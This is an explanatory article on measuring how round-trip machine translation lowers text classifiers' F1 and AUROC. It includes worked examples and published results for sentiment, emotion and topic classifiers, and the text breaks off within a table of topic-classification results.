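# Robustness of text classifiers to round-trip machine translation: F1 loss across languages and measures of cross-lingual consistency

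## What is a round-trip test, and what does a fall in F1 show?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as favourable or unfavourable reviews. A detector is a text classifier that decides whether a text belongs to a class of concern, such as toxic, fraudulent or machine-generated writing. Developers measure classifiers on test sets, which are collections of texts with known correct labels, often in only one language. A message translated from English into Finnish and back may keep its meaning but receive a different label, because the words that led to the first label are gone.

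A round-trip test measures how much a classifier's performance changes when its input has been machine-translated. The tester runs the classifier on labelled texts, translates each text by machine into a second language (the pivot language) and back, runs the same classifier on the back-translated texts, and compares the two results. Researchers often report the difference as a fall in F1, a score that reflects both false positives and false negatives.

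### From scores to F1

Most classifiers give each text a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag the text if its score is above a threshold. Comparing these decisions with the correct labels sorts the texts into the four cells of a confusion matrix. True positives (TP) are texts of the class of concern that the classifier flagged, and false negatives (FN) are those it missed. False positives (FP) are harmless texts that it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are harmless texts that it did not flag.

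Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved the flag, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of positive texts that the detector caught, TP / (TP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that lies closer to the smaller value:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

True negatives do not appear in the formula. They do count towards accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct.

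Macro-F1 is usually calculated by treating each class in turn as the positive one, computing its F1, and averaging the results. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points to a second formula with the same name, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. The two formulas can give results that differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so macro-F1 scores are hard to compare unless their formulas are given.

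Unlike all these scores, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive text has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### The translation step

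Machine translation once required software built for that purpose, but now it is often done by a general-purpose language model instructed to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems. It evaluated 60 systems, of which participants submitted 36 and the other 24 were large language models and popular online services. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting general-purpose models to cover all 23 translation directions. A model translates a document and then revises its latest version seven times, and a model acting as judge compares the eight candidates in pairs to choose the best. A round trip through such a system is a different test from one through the software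 of 2020, so any reported F1 loss depends on the translation system as well as the classifier.

Round-trip translation began as a way to check translated questionnaires. One bilingual person translated the questions, another translated them back, and the researcher compared the result with the original. In the classic study, *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970), 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translated or back-translated six essays. The check can miss a bad translation, because a capable second translator can repair its errors when translating it back.

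*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) applies the same check to language models, using 200 texts and eight sequences of languages. On its quality scale, a score below 80 should trigger human review. Leading open models score above 88 on high-resource sequences but below 50 on low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. The paper tests the models as translators. When a translator is instead used to test a classifier, a bad pivot translation will show up as a fall in the classifier's F1.

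The word "back-translation" has two uses. The first refers to all or part of a round trip. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) divides the trip into a forward translation and a back translation, but notes that other researchers use the term for the whole trip, as Chew, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) do in *Evaluating Machine Translation Solutions for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis*. The second use comes from the training of translation systems. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) took German text that had no English counterpart and machine-translated it into English. They then paired the English output with the original German as extra training data for translation into German, so no text returned to its starting language. Below, back-translation means the return leg of a round trip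 unless a source's own usage requires otherwise.

### Four test conditions

A tester who wants to know what translation does to a classifier can give it four kinds of text.

| Condition | What the classifier reads | Translations | What a difference from the original-text result reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | The labelled texts as people wrote them | None | (baseline) |
| One-way translation | The same texts in another language | One | Damage from translation, together with the classifier's weakness in the other language |
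| Round trip | The same texts, back in their first language | Two | Damage from two translations, with the language held fixed |
| Native text | Different texts, originally written in the other language | None | The classifier's weakness in the other language, together with any difference between the two collections |

One-way tests are common but hard to interpret. Suppose an insult detector reaches an F1 of 0.80 on English texts and 0.65 on their Thai translations. The translator may have made the insults less clear, or the detector may be poor at Thai, and the two scores don't show which caused the drop.

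The two influences can also have opposite effects, as they did in a study by Chew and colleagues. The researchers translated tweets in 16 languages into English with Google Translate and then back again. They classified the sentiment of all three versions with a dictionary-based tool, which adds up the favourable and unfavourable words in a tweet. Median accuracy was 65.36% on the originals, 70.14% on the English translations and 64.03% after the round trip. The researchers suggest that accuracy was higher in English because the tool's English word list is longer than its lists for the other languages, which is a likelier explanation than translation itself helping. The tool uses the same word list for a tweet's original and round-trip versions, and between these median accuracy fell by 1.33 points.

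The results behind that figure varied by language. Accuracy rose after the round trip in ten of the 16 languages, possibly because translation had replaced rare words with common ones that the word list contained. The result also doesn't show how well a detector handles the pivot language, since it may do well on English that has been through Thai and still fail on Thai. Halving the round-trip loss is not a sound way to estimate the loss from one translation, because the second translation can add errors or mask those of the first.

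Testing a model on text originally written in another language can separate the effect of the language from the effect of translation. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) did this for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Native speakers wrote hypotheses in Spanish for sentences from Spanish websites, producing 2,490 examples. Professional translators and a translation system each produced English versions. A multilingual model trained on English examples scored 81.0% on the native Spanish, 78.5% on the machine-translated English and 77.5% on the professionally translated English. Because the model did worse in the language it was trained on, weakness in English is unlikely to explain the fall. The gaps are small, though, and the task may exaggerate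 them, because translating the two sentences separately can remove words they share, which such models rely on heavily. A detector that reads a single text does not have this problem.

Some languages have had no native test data. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, observe that both existing Hebrew test sets for natural language inference were translated from English. A model trained and tested on translated text can raise its score by learning translationese, the regular differences between translated and native text. They therefore built a test set from native Hebrew material and tested models on it before and after training them on translated examples. The three generative models that started lowest gained between 0.01 and 0.19 in macro-F1, while the three strongest lost between 0.26 and 0.29. Translated Hebrew was evidently not a reliable substitute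 for native Hebrew. But native texts differ from the originals in topic, length and difficulty as well as language. Only the one-way and round-trip conditions let a tester compare versions of the same text.

### A worked example

For example, a tester might run a detector with a fixed threshold on 1,000 English texts, 100 of which are positive. The tester counts the labels the detector assigns to the original texts, then counts them again after the texts have been machine-translated into another language and back.

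| | Original text | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 60 |
| False negatives | 20 | 40 |
| False positives | 20 | 15 |
| True negatives | 880 | 885 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.800 | 0.686 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.889 | 0.828 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 94.5% |

F1 is 160 / (160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80 on the original texts and 120 / (120 + 15 + 40) = 0.686 after the round trip. The absolute drop is 11.4 points, and the relative drop is 0.114 / 0.80 = 14.3%.

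Publications report either relative or absolute drops, and a percent sign does not show which. *The Impact of Indirect Machine Translation on Sentiment Classification* (2020) gives an accuracy of 0.683 for English feedback translated into French, "a decrease of 6.2%", and 0.673 for the same feedback in Spanish, a decrease of 7.6%. Both decreases are measured from the same English accuracy, and they give the same value for it (about 0.728) only if they are relative. The absolute losses are about 4.5 and 5.5 points.

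All of the F1 loss in the worked example comes from recall. The detector flags fewer texts after the trip, but its precision stays at 0.80 (80 / 100 before, 60 / 75 after). The number of positive texts it misses doubles, from 20 to 40. A moderator who reviews only flagged texts would not notice this, and would see fewer false alarms. An increase in false alarms could have caused an equal fall in F1, with quite different consequences for whoever runs the detector, so a report of F1 loss should also give precision and recall.

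The size of the loss depends on the score used. For the same set of verdicts, F1 falls by 11.4 points but accuracy falls by only 1.5, because 900 of the 1,000 texts are negative and the detector handles those slightly better than before. A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 90% on this set. Macro-F1 falls by 6.1 points, about half as much as F1, because the F1 of the negative class makes up half the average and hardly changes (from 0.978 to 0.970). Under the second formula that Opitz describes, the fall would be 5.6 points.

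The size of the F1 loss also depends on the share of positive texts. If the detector keeps the same error rates within each class but the test set holds 500 positive and 500 negative texts, F1 falls from 0.878 to 0.742 after the round trip. The loss is then 13.6 points instead of 11.4, although the detector is no more fragile. Opitz shows that the share of positives affects macro-F1 but not recall averaged over the classes. This share stays constant within one round-trip test, provided that translation does not change any text's correct label. It often varies across languages, so a larger F1 loss in one language may reflect only a different mix of positive and negative texts.

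The four counts also don't show how the underlying scores changed. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, point out that any change in a model's scores that preserves their order leaves the AUROC the same, however large the change. If a round trip lowered every score by 0.1, the detector would rank the texts as well as before, but texts that had scored just above the threshold would now fall below it. This could explain the example, where both positive and negative texts lost flags. The example would fit equally well if translation had erased the evidence in some of the positive texts and pushed them far down the ranking. A lower threshold would recover most of the loss in the first case and much less in the second. Someone who uses the detector has to set the threshold before the texts arrive, so the loss in F1 matters to them in both cases, but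 only the AUROC, measured before and after the trip, helps to tell the two causes apart.

Lastly, the counts show only net changes. If true positives fall by 20, the classifier may have stopped flagging 20 texts, or it may have stopped flagging 30 and started flagging 10 others. Only a comparison of its predictions for each text before and after translation can distinguish the two cases.

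## What does a round trip change in a text, and does the label survive?

When a classifier's prediction for a text flips after a round trip, the classifier may have misclassified a text that still deserves its original label, or the translation may have changed the text so much that the label no longer fits. F1 falls in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester has to know how translation changes wording and meaning, and which of those changes matter for that label.

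### How much wording and meaning survive

Researchers compare a text with its round-trip version using three main kinds of score. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the original. COMET-type scores come from neural networks trained on human ratings of translations and estimate translation quality, including how well the meaning survives. Embedding similarity represents each text's content as a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists align. A score near 1 is good on all three.

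In *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, Kopanov and Atanasova (2026) applied all three to 200 English passages of 200 to 250 words each. Two language models had written the passages in ten genres, including news, stories and contracts. In the first phase, Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each translated every passage along six routes. Three routes had a single pivot language (Bulgarian, Russian or Chinese) and three had two. In the second phase, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano did the same on two of the routes, one through Bulgarian and one through Bulgarian and then Russian. Each system repeated every round trip ten times, using the output of one pass as the input to the next. The study comprises 80,000 operations, counting each translation of a passage into the next language as one.

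The first pass changed much of the wording. Average BLEU against the original ranged from 0.27 to 0.48 for Google Translate and from 0.42 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini, depending on the route and on which model had written the passages. After ten passes, xCOMET, a COMET-type score, averaged 0.222 for Google Translate and 0.526 for GPT-4o mini. Embedding similarity, which the researchers computed only for the two Bulgarian routes, still averaged at least 0.85 for every system.

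Classifiers are usually tested on text that has made one round trip, so it matters how much of the damage happens on the first pass. With GPT-4o mini, it all happened then. On the Bulgarian route, the xCOMET score for one set of passages was 0.639 after the first pass and 0.640 after the tenth. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a further 5–10% of its first-pass score by the tenth pass, and GPT-5 nano lost 8–19%. Google Translate's scores stopped changing after about five passes, because by then the sentences were coming back unchanged and it always gives the same translation for the same input.

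Translations that kept more of the original wording did not always keep more of the meaning. After ten passes through Bulgarian, Google Translate preserved slightly more of the wording than GPT-5 nano on the same set of passages (BLEU 0.454 against 0.431) but much less of the meaning (xCOMET 0.331 against 0.559).

Kopanov and Atanasova conclude that round trips consistently fail to preserve meaning, but their own manual check of 54 outputs suggests that the low scores exaggerate the loss. One news passage came back almost word for word but scored 0.012 because xCOMET counted formatting marks and proper names as critical errors. Another version of the passage had the same score and one serious error, "overestimate" in place of "underestimate". High scores were unreliable too. Of 13 legal outputs that scored above 0.72, ten contained changes with legal consequences. One, which scored 0.895,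 replaced "harassment" with "violence". The averages ranked the four systems in the same order as the manual check, so they are useful for choosing a translator, but they cannot show whether a particular text has kept its meaning. The passages were machine-written, and human writing may lose more or less meaning.

The benchmark by Skorobogat and colleagues is a harder test because each text passes through four languages before it returns to English. A language model judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The benchmark ranks models by the share of their outputs that score at least 80. Gemini 3 Flash leads the 22 model configurations with 87%, followed by Qwen3.5-397B with 74%, and the average is 53%. Gemini 3 Flash falls from 97% on sequences of well-resourced languages to 59% on the African and South American sequences, where the next-best model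 reaches 32%.

The pass rate also depends on the type of text. On average, 62% of outputs pass when the text tests basic logical meaning, but only 31% pass when it is informal, with slang, idioms and changes of register. Many detectors work mainly on informal text such as comments and chat messages. A tester who checks the translator on news articles and then uses it on chat messages will overestimate how much survives.

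Even on the right kind of text, a good score does not guarantee that the label survives, because all these scores summarise the whole text and a label can depend on one word. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) gives an example from automatic word replacement, a related technique. The original sentence is a question about which fowl "grabs the spotlight" after the Year of the Monkey. Word replacement changed the quoted phrase to "growled at claw", yet the embedding similarity was 0.92, above the paper's cut-off of 0.90 for keeping a sentence.

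Emotion classifiers also perform worse on round-trip translations that score well for quality. In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) used three small language models to translate a test set of 7,386 English Reddit comments, labelled for 22 emotions, into German, French, Spanish, Italian and Polish and back. Each model's average COMET score was between 0.856 and 0.872, which they describe as high fidelity, but the emotion classifiers' macro-F1 still fell by 2.9 to 4.9 points.

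### What translation changes

Round-trip translation often removes rare words. The English words "turgid", "ponderous" and "heavy" may all become the same word in the pivot language, which is then likely to be translated back as the most common English equivalent. A review of "a turgid, lachrymose film" then comes back as "a heavy, sad film". The review is still unfavourable, but a classifier that relied on "turgid" can no longer use that word. The change can also help a classifier whose vocabulary includes "sad" but not "lachrymose", an effect that Chew and colleagues suspected was behind their gains in accuracy.

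Slang and insults are harder to translate faithfully. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) lists five ways to translate non-standard writing: correct it, copy it, replace it with an equivalent in the other language, leave it out, or censor it. For example, "ur such a clown lol" might come back as "You are such a clown" or as "You are being a bit silly". The first version has standard spelling, so a toxicity detector may recognise the insult more easily, while the second is hardly an insult.

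Some researchers try to prevent softening through their instructions to the translator. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection in Urdu, uses a prompt that asks for the exact tone and intensity and adds "do not soften or sanitise". *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) asks the translator to keep slang, vulgarity and aggression when translating English tweets into Polish. The sample translation in its prompt is harsher than the original, turning "smh" ("shaking my head") into a Polish swear word. These prompts show that researchers expect softening, but they don't measure how often it happens. When Wiśniewski and Czudy asked their translators to preserve emotion, tone and intensity, 27.5% to 71.0% of the outputs changed, but the F1 loss stayed about the same.

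Studies of toxicity in translation mostly measure added toxicity rather than deleted toxicity. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, defines added toxicity as output with more toxic items than the source, and deleted toxicity as output with fewer. It measures only added toxicity, on the grounds that users of translation find it worse. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) found added toxicity in 0% to 5% of translations, depending on the output language, with the highest rates mostly in low-resource languages. Human evaluation of eight translation directions confirmed the problem. Added toxicity may cause a toxicity detector to flag harmless texts. Deleted toxicity, which these studies do not measure, could lower the detector's recall.

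Some translation errors reverse a statement or change what it refers to. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a report on an earlier system for many languages, lists reversed meaning, wrong names or numbers, and added toxicity among catastrophic mistranslations. "I wouldn't say the staff weren't helpful" can lose one of its two negatives and become a complaint, which changes the correct label. If "Transfer the fee to Norbank" comes back as "Transfer the fee to the northern bank", the message may be just as fraudulent and the correct label the same, but a detector that had learned the bank's name no longer finds it.

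Translation can also drop part of a text. "Lovely room, great breakfast, and then they charged my card twice" might come back as "Lovely room and a great breakfast", which is no longer a complaint. Kopanov and Atanasova saw small omissions like this in legal text. All four round trips of one clause through language models dropped the word "officers" from a list of protected people.

Sometimes the translator leaves part of the text untranslated. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) used the commercial service DeepL to translate 300 English political tweets into Polish and Russian, and found errors in about 7% of the translations. In most of these, DeepL had translated only the first part of the tweet. Placeholders for user names at the start of a tweet sometimes stopped the translation altogether. Manual correction reduced the error rate to 1%. This fault is easy to miss in a round trip,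 because English that was never translated comes back unchanged and makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

A translator may also refuse a text. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), the translator's safety filter blocked ten of 17,495 attempts to translate African American English into standard American English, chiefly for violent insults or for sexual content that referred to minors. The share is tiny, but blocked texts are likely to be among the clearest positives in a test of a toxicity detector. Discarding them leaves positives that are harder to detect on average, while keeping the refusal message as the translation gives the detector a harmless text labelled "toxic".

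Even a translation with no errors leaves traces of translationese. "Kids love it too, by the way" might come back as "Incidentally, it is also popular with children", which means the same but is more formal. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise translated text from features such as vocabulary variety, sentence length, function words (like "the" and "also") and sequences of parts of speech. On long extracts from European Parliament proceedings, the classifiers distinguished human translations from native text with over 99% accuracy in German, Spanish, Greek and English. On shorter Wikipedia extracts in Pashto, accuracy was 87.5%. The English classifier was trained only on human translations but also identified about 90% of machine translations, so the two kinds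 of translation have a good deal in common.

Part of the trace that translation leaves is grammatical. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, replaced every word in paragraphs from novels with its part of speech, and their classifier still separated translated from original English with an accuracy of 76% and an AUROC of 0.847. The two corpora may also differ in period and genre, which could account for some of the separation. But any detector that relies on style may respond to such traces, even if every word is translated correctly.

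People are poor at noticing the features that make a text look translated to a classifier. Valentini and colleagues' classifier labelled as translated 60.2% of the passages that Google's Gemini model had written directly in German, while a native speaker who read a small sample of single sentences labelled none of Gemini's that way. The comparison is rough because the classifier had whole passages to work with, but the annotators' explanations suggest a reason for the difference. They mostly mentioned odd words, and rarely the frequency of ordinary ones. The classifier's strongest sign of native German was frequent use of *auch* ("also"), which a reader can't judge from one sentence. A person who finds a round-trip text natural may therefore have missed changes that affect a detector's score.

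### How the changes reach the verdict

Round-trip translation changes a text's label only if it moves the score across the threshold. If a detector flags texts that score above 0.50, a message at 0.57 loses its flag when translation lowers its score by 0.07, while a message at 0.95 would have to lose 0.45. Texts near the threshold therefore flip most easily. Two detectors with the same F1 on the original texts can lose very different amounts of F1 because one had more texts just above the threshold. Short messages are especially likely to lose their flag if their whole score depends on one word, whereas a long message with five insults can lose two of them and still be flagged.

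The table shows scores for five positive and five negative texts, in the same order throughout. It covers the two cases from the previous section, a uniform fall in scores and a loss of evidence in some texts, as well as a case between them.

| | Original | Every text loses 0.20 | Only positive texts lose 0.20 | Two positive texts lose their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of positive texts | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.37 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.37 | 0.95, 0.22, 0.75, 0.12, 0.57 |
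| Scores of negative texts | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 |
| F1 at a threshold of 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Best F1 at any threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In all three cases the detector misses two of the five positive texts and raises no false alarms, so F1 is 6 / (6 + 0 + 2) = 0.75. The uniform loss leaves the AUROC at 1.00, and a threshold of 0.30 would restore a perfect F1, although finding it requires labelled translations. When two positive texts lose their evidence, their scores fall among those of the negatives. Only 16 of the 25 pairs of a positive and a negative text are then in the right order, so the AUROC is 16 / 25 = 0.64. No threshold gives a higher F1 than the old one, because any threshold low enough to catch another positive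 text also flags at least four negatives.

Softening might produce the middle case. If translation weakens insults, it lowers the scores of texts that contain them and has little effect on the rest. This moves the two classes closer together, so a new threshold recovers only part of the loss. Omissions and reversed negations are closer to the last case, because they severely damage a few texts and leave most intact. Translationese is the most likely source of a uniform shift, since it affects every translated text to some degree. Scores can also shift upwards. If every score in the original column rose by 0.15, one negative text would reach 0.55 and become a false alarm. A real round trip probably combines all of these effects.

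### Classifier errors and changed labels

The calculations above assume that the positive texts are still positive after translation. Researchers often make the same assumption when they use round trips to create extra training data. *Exploring multi-task multi-lingual learning of transformer models for hate speech* (2021) states that the new text can keep the original's label because it should have a similar meaning. Any robustness test that compares a classifier's predictions on translated texts with the original labels relies on the same reasoning.

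If the round trip changes the correct label, the test can count right decisions as errors and wrong ones as successes. Suppose "You are a useless idiot" comes back as "You are not much help". A detector that stops flagging the text is probably right, but the test counts an error. If it keeps flagging the text, the test counts a success even though the flag may now be wrong. A drop in F1 indicates a weakness in the detector only when the insult survives translation and the detector stops flagging it.

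Wiśniewski and Czudy treat any drop in F1 as a sign that the translation has lost emotion, while someone testing robustness might blame the classifier for the same drop. The paper's figures suggest that lost emotion doesn't fully explain the drop. With the best of the three translators, the classifier ModernBERT lost 2.9 points and the older BERT lost 3.7. Both received identical texts with identical labels, so some of the difference must come from the classifiers. This comparison can't show how much of the remaining loss comes from translations that no longer fit their labels, because those would hurt both classifiers.

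To check whether the label survives, people have to label the translated texts again. The annotators should follow the original labelling guidelines without seeing the source text or the detector's prediction, which could influence them. They should also relabel some of the untranslated originals, because annotators often disagree about insults and emotions, and some labels would change on a second reading even without translation. If annotators change 6% of the labels on the originals and 10% on the round-trip versions, translation accounts for only about four percentage points.

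In the previous section's worked example, a detector caught 80 of 100 positive texts before the trip and 60 after it. Suppose annotators read the 100 translated texts and decide that ten of them, all among the 40 that the detector missed, no longer belong to the class. The detector was then right about those ten, and it missed 30 of the remaining 90 positive texts. F1 after the trip becomes 120 / (120 + 15 + 30) = 0.727 instead of 0.686, so changed labels would explain about 4 of the 11.4 points lost. The annotators would also have to check the negative texts, in case translation had made some of them toxic.

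Published checks are usually more limited. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* reports a manual check of the first 500 sentences from each of four methods for making new training text, including round-trip translation. All four methods changed many labels. Discarding sentences with an embedding similarity below 0.90 reduced the number, but in a robustness test this filter would make the classifier look better by removing the hardest cases, the texts that translation altered most. The first 500 sentences are also not a random sample, so the rate among them may not hold for the rest.

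Other human evaluations measure readability, but a readable text can still have lost its label. *NAP at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) used translation to make training data for a detector of persuasion techniques. Annotators judged round-trip versions of ten texts in each language and found that readability had hardly suffered. Griebel and Underwood even found a slight negative correlation between how closely a translated paragraph resembled original English and its COMET-type score for faithfulness (−0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words, and close to zero for longer ones).

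The sample of texts to relabel must include some whose verdicts did not change after translation. Relabelling only the texts whose verdicts flipped would identify cases where the detector was right to change its verdict, but would miss those where the label changed and the verdict should have changed too. Relabelling also works only if annotators can recognise the class by reading. This is doubtful for machine-generated text, where even the correct label after translation is disputed.

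## How much do sentiment, topic and reading-level classifiers lose?

In most published tests, sentiment and emotion classifiers lost less than five points of accuracy or macro-F1 after round-trip translation. The largest sentiment loss, nine points, occurred on Japanese text with a poor translator. Topic classifiers changed at least a tenth of their correct predictions, but that figure overstates their loss of accuracy. Reading-level classifiers gave most round-trip translations about the same average level as the originals.

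### Sentiment

*The Impact of Indirect Machine Translation on Sentiment Classification* (2020) provides an early measurement. The researchers collected short customer comments about hotels, restaurants and software in French, Spanish and Japanese. For each language, they trained a small neural network to tell favourable comments from complaints, requests and the like. They then translated the test comments into English and back, using translation systems they had built.

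| Language | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on English translations | Accuracy after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 78.8% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Spanish | 85.6% | 80.5% | 85.2% |
| Japanese | 81.6% | 65.9% | 72.6% |

The French loss is about four of 400 test comments and the Spanish loss about one of 300, so both could easily be chance. The Japanese loss is nine points, or about 27 of 300 comments. The Japanese translators were also much worse than the others, with BLEU scores of 0.09 and 0.13 on a sample of news commentary, against 0.32 to 0.40 for French and Spanish. They turned the one-word Japanese comment "location" into a string of repetitions. The nine-point loss is therefore due more to those translators than to the Japanese language.

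In all three languages, accuracy was lower on the English translations than on the round-trip comments, even though the latter had been translated twice. The English classifier was the weakest of the set, with 72.8% accuracy on comments written in English. In a one-way test, some of its own errors would therefore have looked like losses from translation.

Some of the loss probably arose because translation changed the sentiment of the text. The Spanish comment *seguro volveré* ("I will definitely come back") returned as *voy a devolver el seguro* ("I am going to return the insurance"), which few annotators would still label favourable.

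Chew and colleagues tested many more languages, and their dictionary-based tool lost 1.33 points of accuracy on a round trip through English. They used 20,000 tweets in each of 13 European languages, labeled by human annotators, and 9,000 each in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Other classifiers labeled the tweets in those last three languages, so accuracy there means agreement with another program.

Accuracy fell in Albanian, Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, Slovenian and Spanish, and rose in the other ten languages. The researchers attribute the rises to translation replacing rare words with common ones in the tool's dictionary. This explanation fits such short texts well. The dictionary scores only a few hundred or a few thousand words in each language, and a tweet may contain one or two of them, or none, so a single replacement can determine the result. The 2020 study also found this kind of replacement.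 Its translation systems changed the colloquial French *sympa* ("nice") to *agréable* ("pleasant"), which occurs 13 times as often in their training text.

The explanation is plausible, but the figures for single languages vary too much between samples to support strong conclusions. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (Chew, Weisman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, used the same method on a larger sample of tweets from the same collections. Accuracy fell by only 0.41 points, from 65.17% to 64.76%. Scores for Bulgarian and Slovenian rose in that sample and fell in the later one, while scores for Slovak fell and then rose. Only Albanian, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish had lower scores after translation in both samples.

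The difference between the two samples indicates the uncertainty better than the confidence intervals in either version. The later version gives a 99% interval of 65.35% to 65.38% for accuracy on the original tweets. That is too narrow, because sampling error would put the limits about 0.2 points on either side even if all 287,000 tweets had counted. A loss of about one point is still credible, but the results are too uncertain to rank the 16 languages.

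The tool does not use word order and would miss a reversed negation, which should change the output of a classifier that processes the whole sentence. It is also sensitive to the choice between synonyms, which a modern language model may treat as equivalent. Its loss could therefore be larger or smaller than a neural classifier's on the same tweets.

The researchers also excluded neutral tweets, because the tool labels most short texts neutral, which makes the three versions hard to compare. But this exclusion can hide errors caused by translation. Suppose the only scored word in a complaint is "dreadful", and translation replaces it with an unscored phrase. The tool now labels the complaint neutral, so the accuracy figure omits it, although anyone using the tool to find complaints would miss it.

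### Emotion

Sentiment tests usually have two or three classes, and a translation can weaken a feeling without changing its class. Emotion labels are finer, and Troiano, Klinger and Padó (2020) studied seven emotions in *Lost in Back-Translation*, with German and Russian as the pivot languages. They found that round trips lose some of the emotion in a text, and that recurring changes in wording, such as a change of modality from "must" to "should", toned emotions down or amplified them.

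Wiśniewski and Czudy tested newer translators and classifiers on 22 emotions. Their best combination of translator and classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.561 on the original English comments. After a round trip, it scored 0.537 through German, 0.534 through French, 0.531 through Italian and 0.521 through Polish. The paper gives an average of 0.548 for Spanish, a loss of only 1.3 points, but the Spanish scores for the 22 emotions in the same table average 0.538. Only the lower value fits the overall loss of 2.9 points that the paper reports for this combination. With that value, Spanish and German are nearly level, and the loss across the five pivots ranges from 2.3 points for Spanish to 4.0 for Polish.

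The losses vary more between emotions than between pivot languages. F1 for anger fell from 0.568 to an average of 0.472, a loss of 9.6 points, with a large drop for every pivot. F1 for gratitude fell only about 1.5 points from 0.920, and F1 for confusion hardly changed. This is probably because people express gratitude with a few standard words that machine translation handles well, while anger often depends on slang and swearing.

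These figures come from the most favourable combination. Wiśniewski and Czudy also found the worst combination of translator, prompt, classifier and pivot for each emotion, with which desire lost 21.8 points, fear 17.5 and anger 15.7. A tester who wants to find angry comments would learn little from a macro-F1 loss of three points, because the stable emotions account for most of that average.

### Topic

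In published tests, round-trip translation changed many topic classifications, even though a topic is often still clear after a few words are lost. A sentence about a football match, for example, usually contains several words that indicate its topic, and translation is unlikely to remove them all.

The 2023 version of the tweet study included a topic test in 14 languages. Chew and colleagues used a program to cluster the original tweets by vocabulary, then assigned the round-trip translations to those clusters. With two clusters, 78% of the translations were assigned to the same cluster as their originals, compared with 52% expected by chance. With ten or more clusters, about 60% were, compared with 10% by chance. The 60% is the stronger result because it is further above chance.

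Nobody had labelled these tweets by topic, so the test can measure flips but not accuracy. A tweet that moved to another cluster may have been in the wrong one before. The 2025 version replaced the agreement rate with a similarity score between each tweet's old and new topics. Chew and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.98 with two clusters and 0.80 with 200. The new score looks much better partly because a tweet that moves from one football topic to another receives some credit, while an agreement rate counts that move as a complete failure.

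*Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025), a study of classifier security in up to 70 languages, includes the broadest test with correct labels. Lent used two collections of single sentences. SIB200 covers seven topics, such as travel and health, and comes from Wikimedia sites. Taxi1500 covers six topics and consists of Bible verses. For each language, Lent trained classifiers from eight language models, then translated the test sentences into Zulu and back with a compact version of NLLB-200, the system described in *No Language Left Behind*. Zulu is at most distantly related to the languages in the study.

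Lent translated only the sentences that a classifier had already labelled correctly, an average of 134 per classifier, and reported the share it misclassified after translation. The table gives this share for five of the eight models. It covers the 45 languages in all eight models' training data, of which eight are low-resource, 30 medium-resource and seven high-resource. The Goldfish models are small, and each was trained on one language, while the other three were trained on about 100 languages or more.

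| Model | SIB200: low | SIB200: medium | SIB200: high | Taxi1500: low | Taxi1500: medium | Taxi1500: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB of training text | 37% | 36% | 33% | 38% | 40% | 39% |
| Goldfish, 1,000 MB of training text | 15% | 17% | 12% | 21% | 26% | 23% |
| mBERT | 34% | 23% | 14% | 32% | 27% | 24% |
| XLM-R large | 13% | 15% | 11% | 20% | 23% | 18% |
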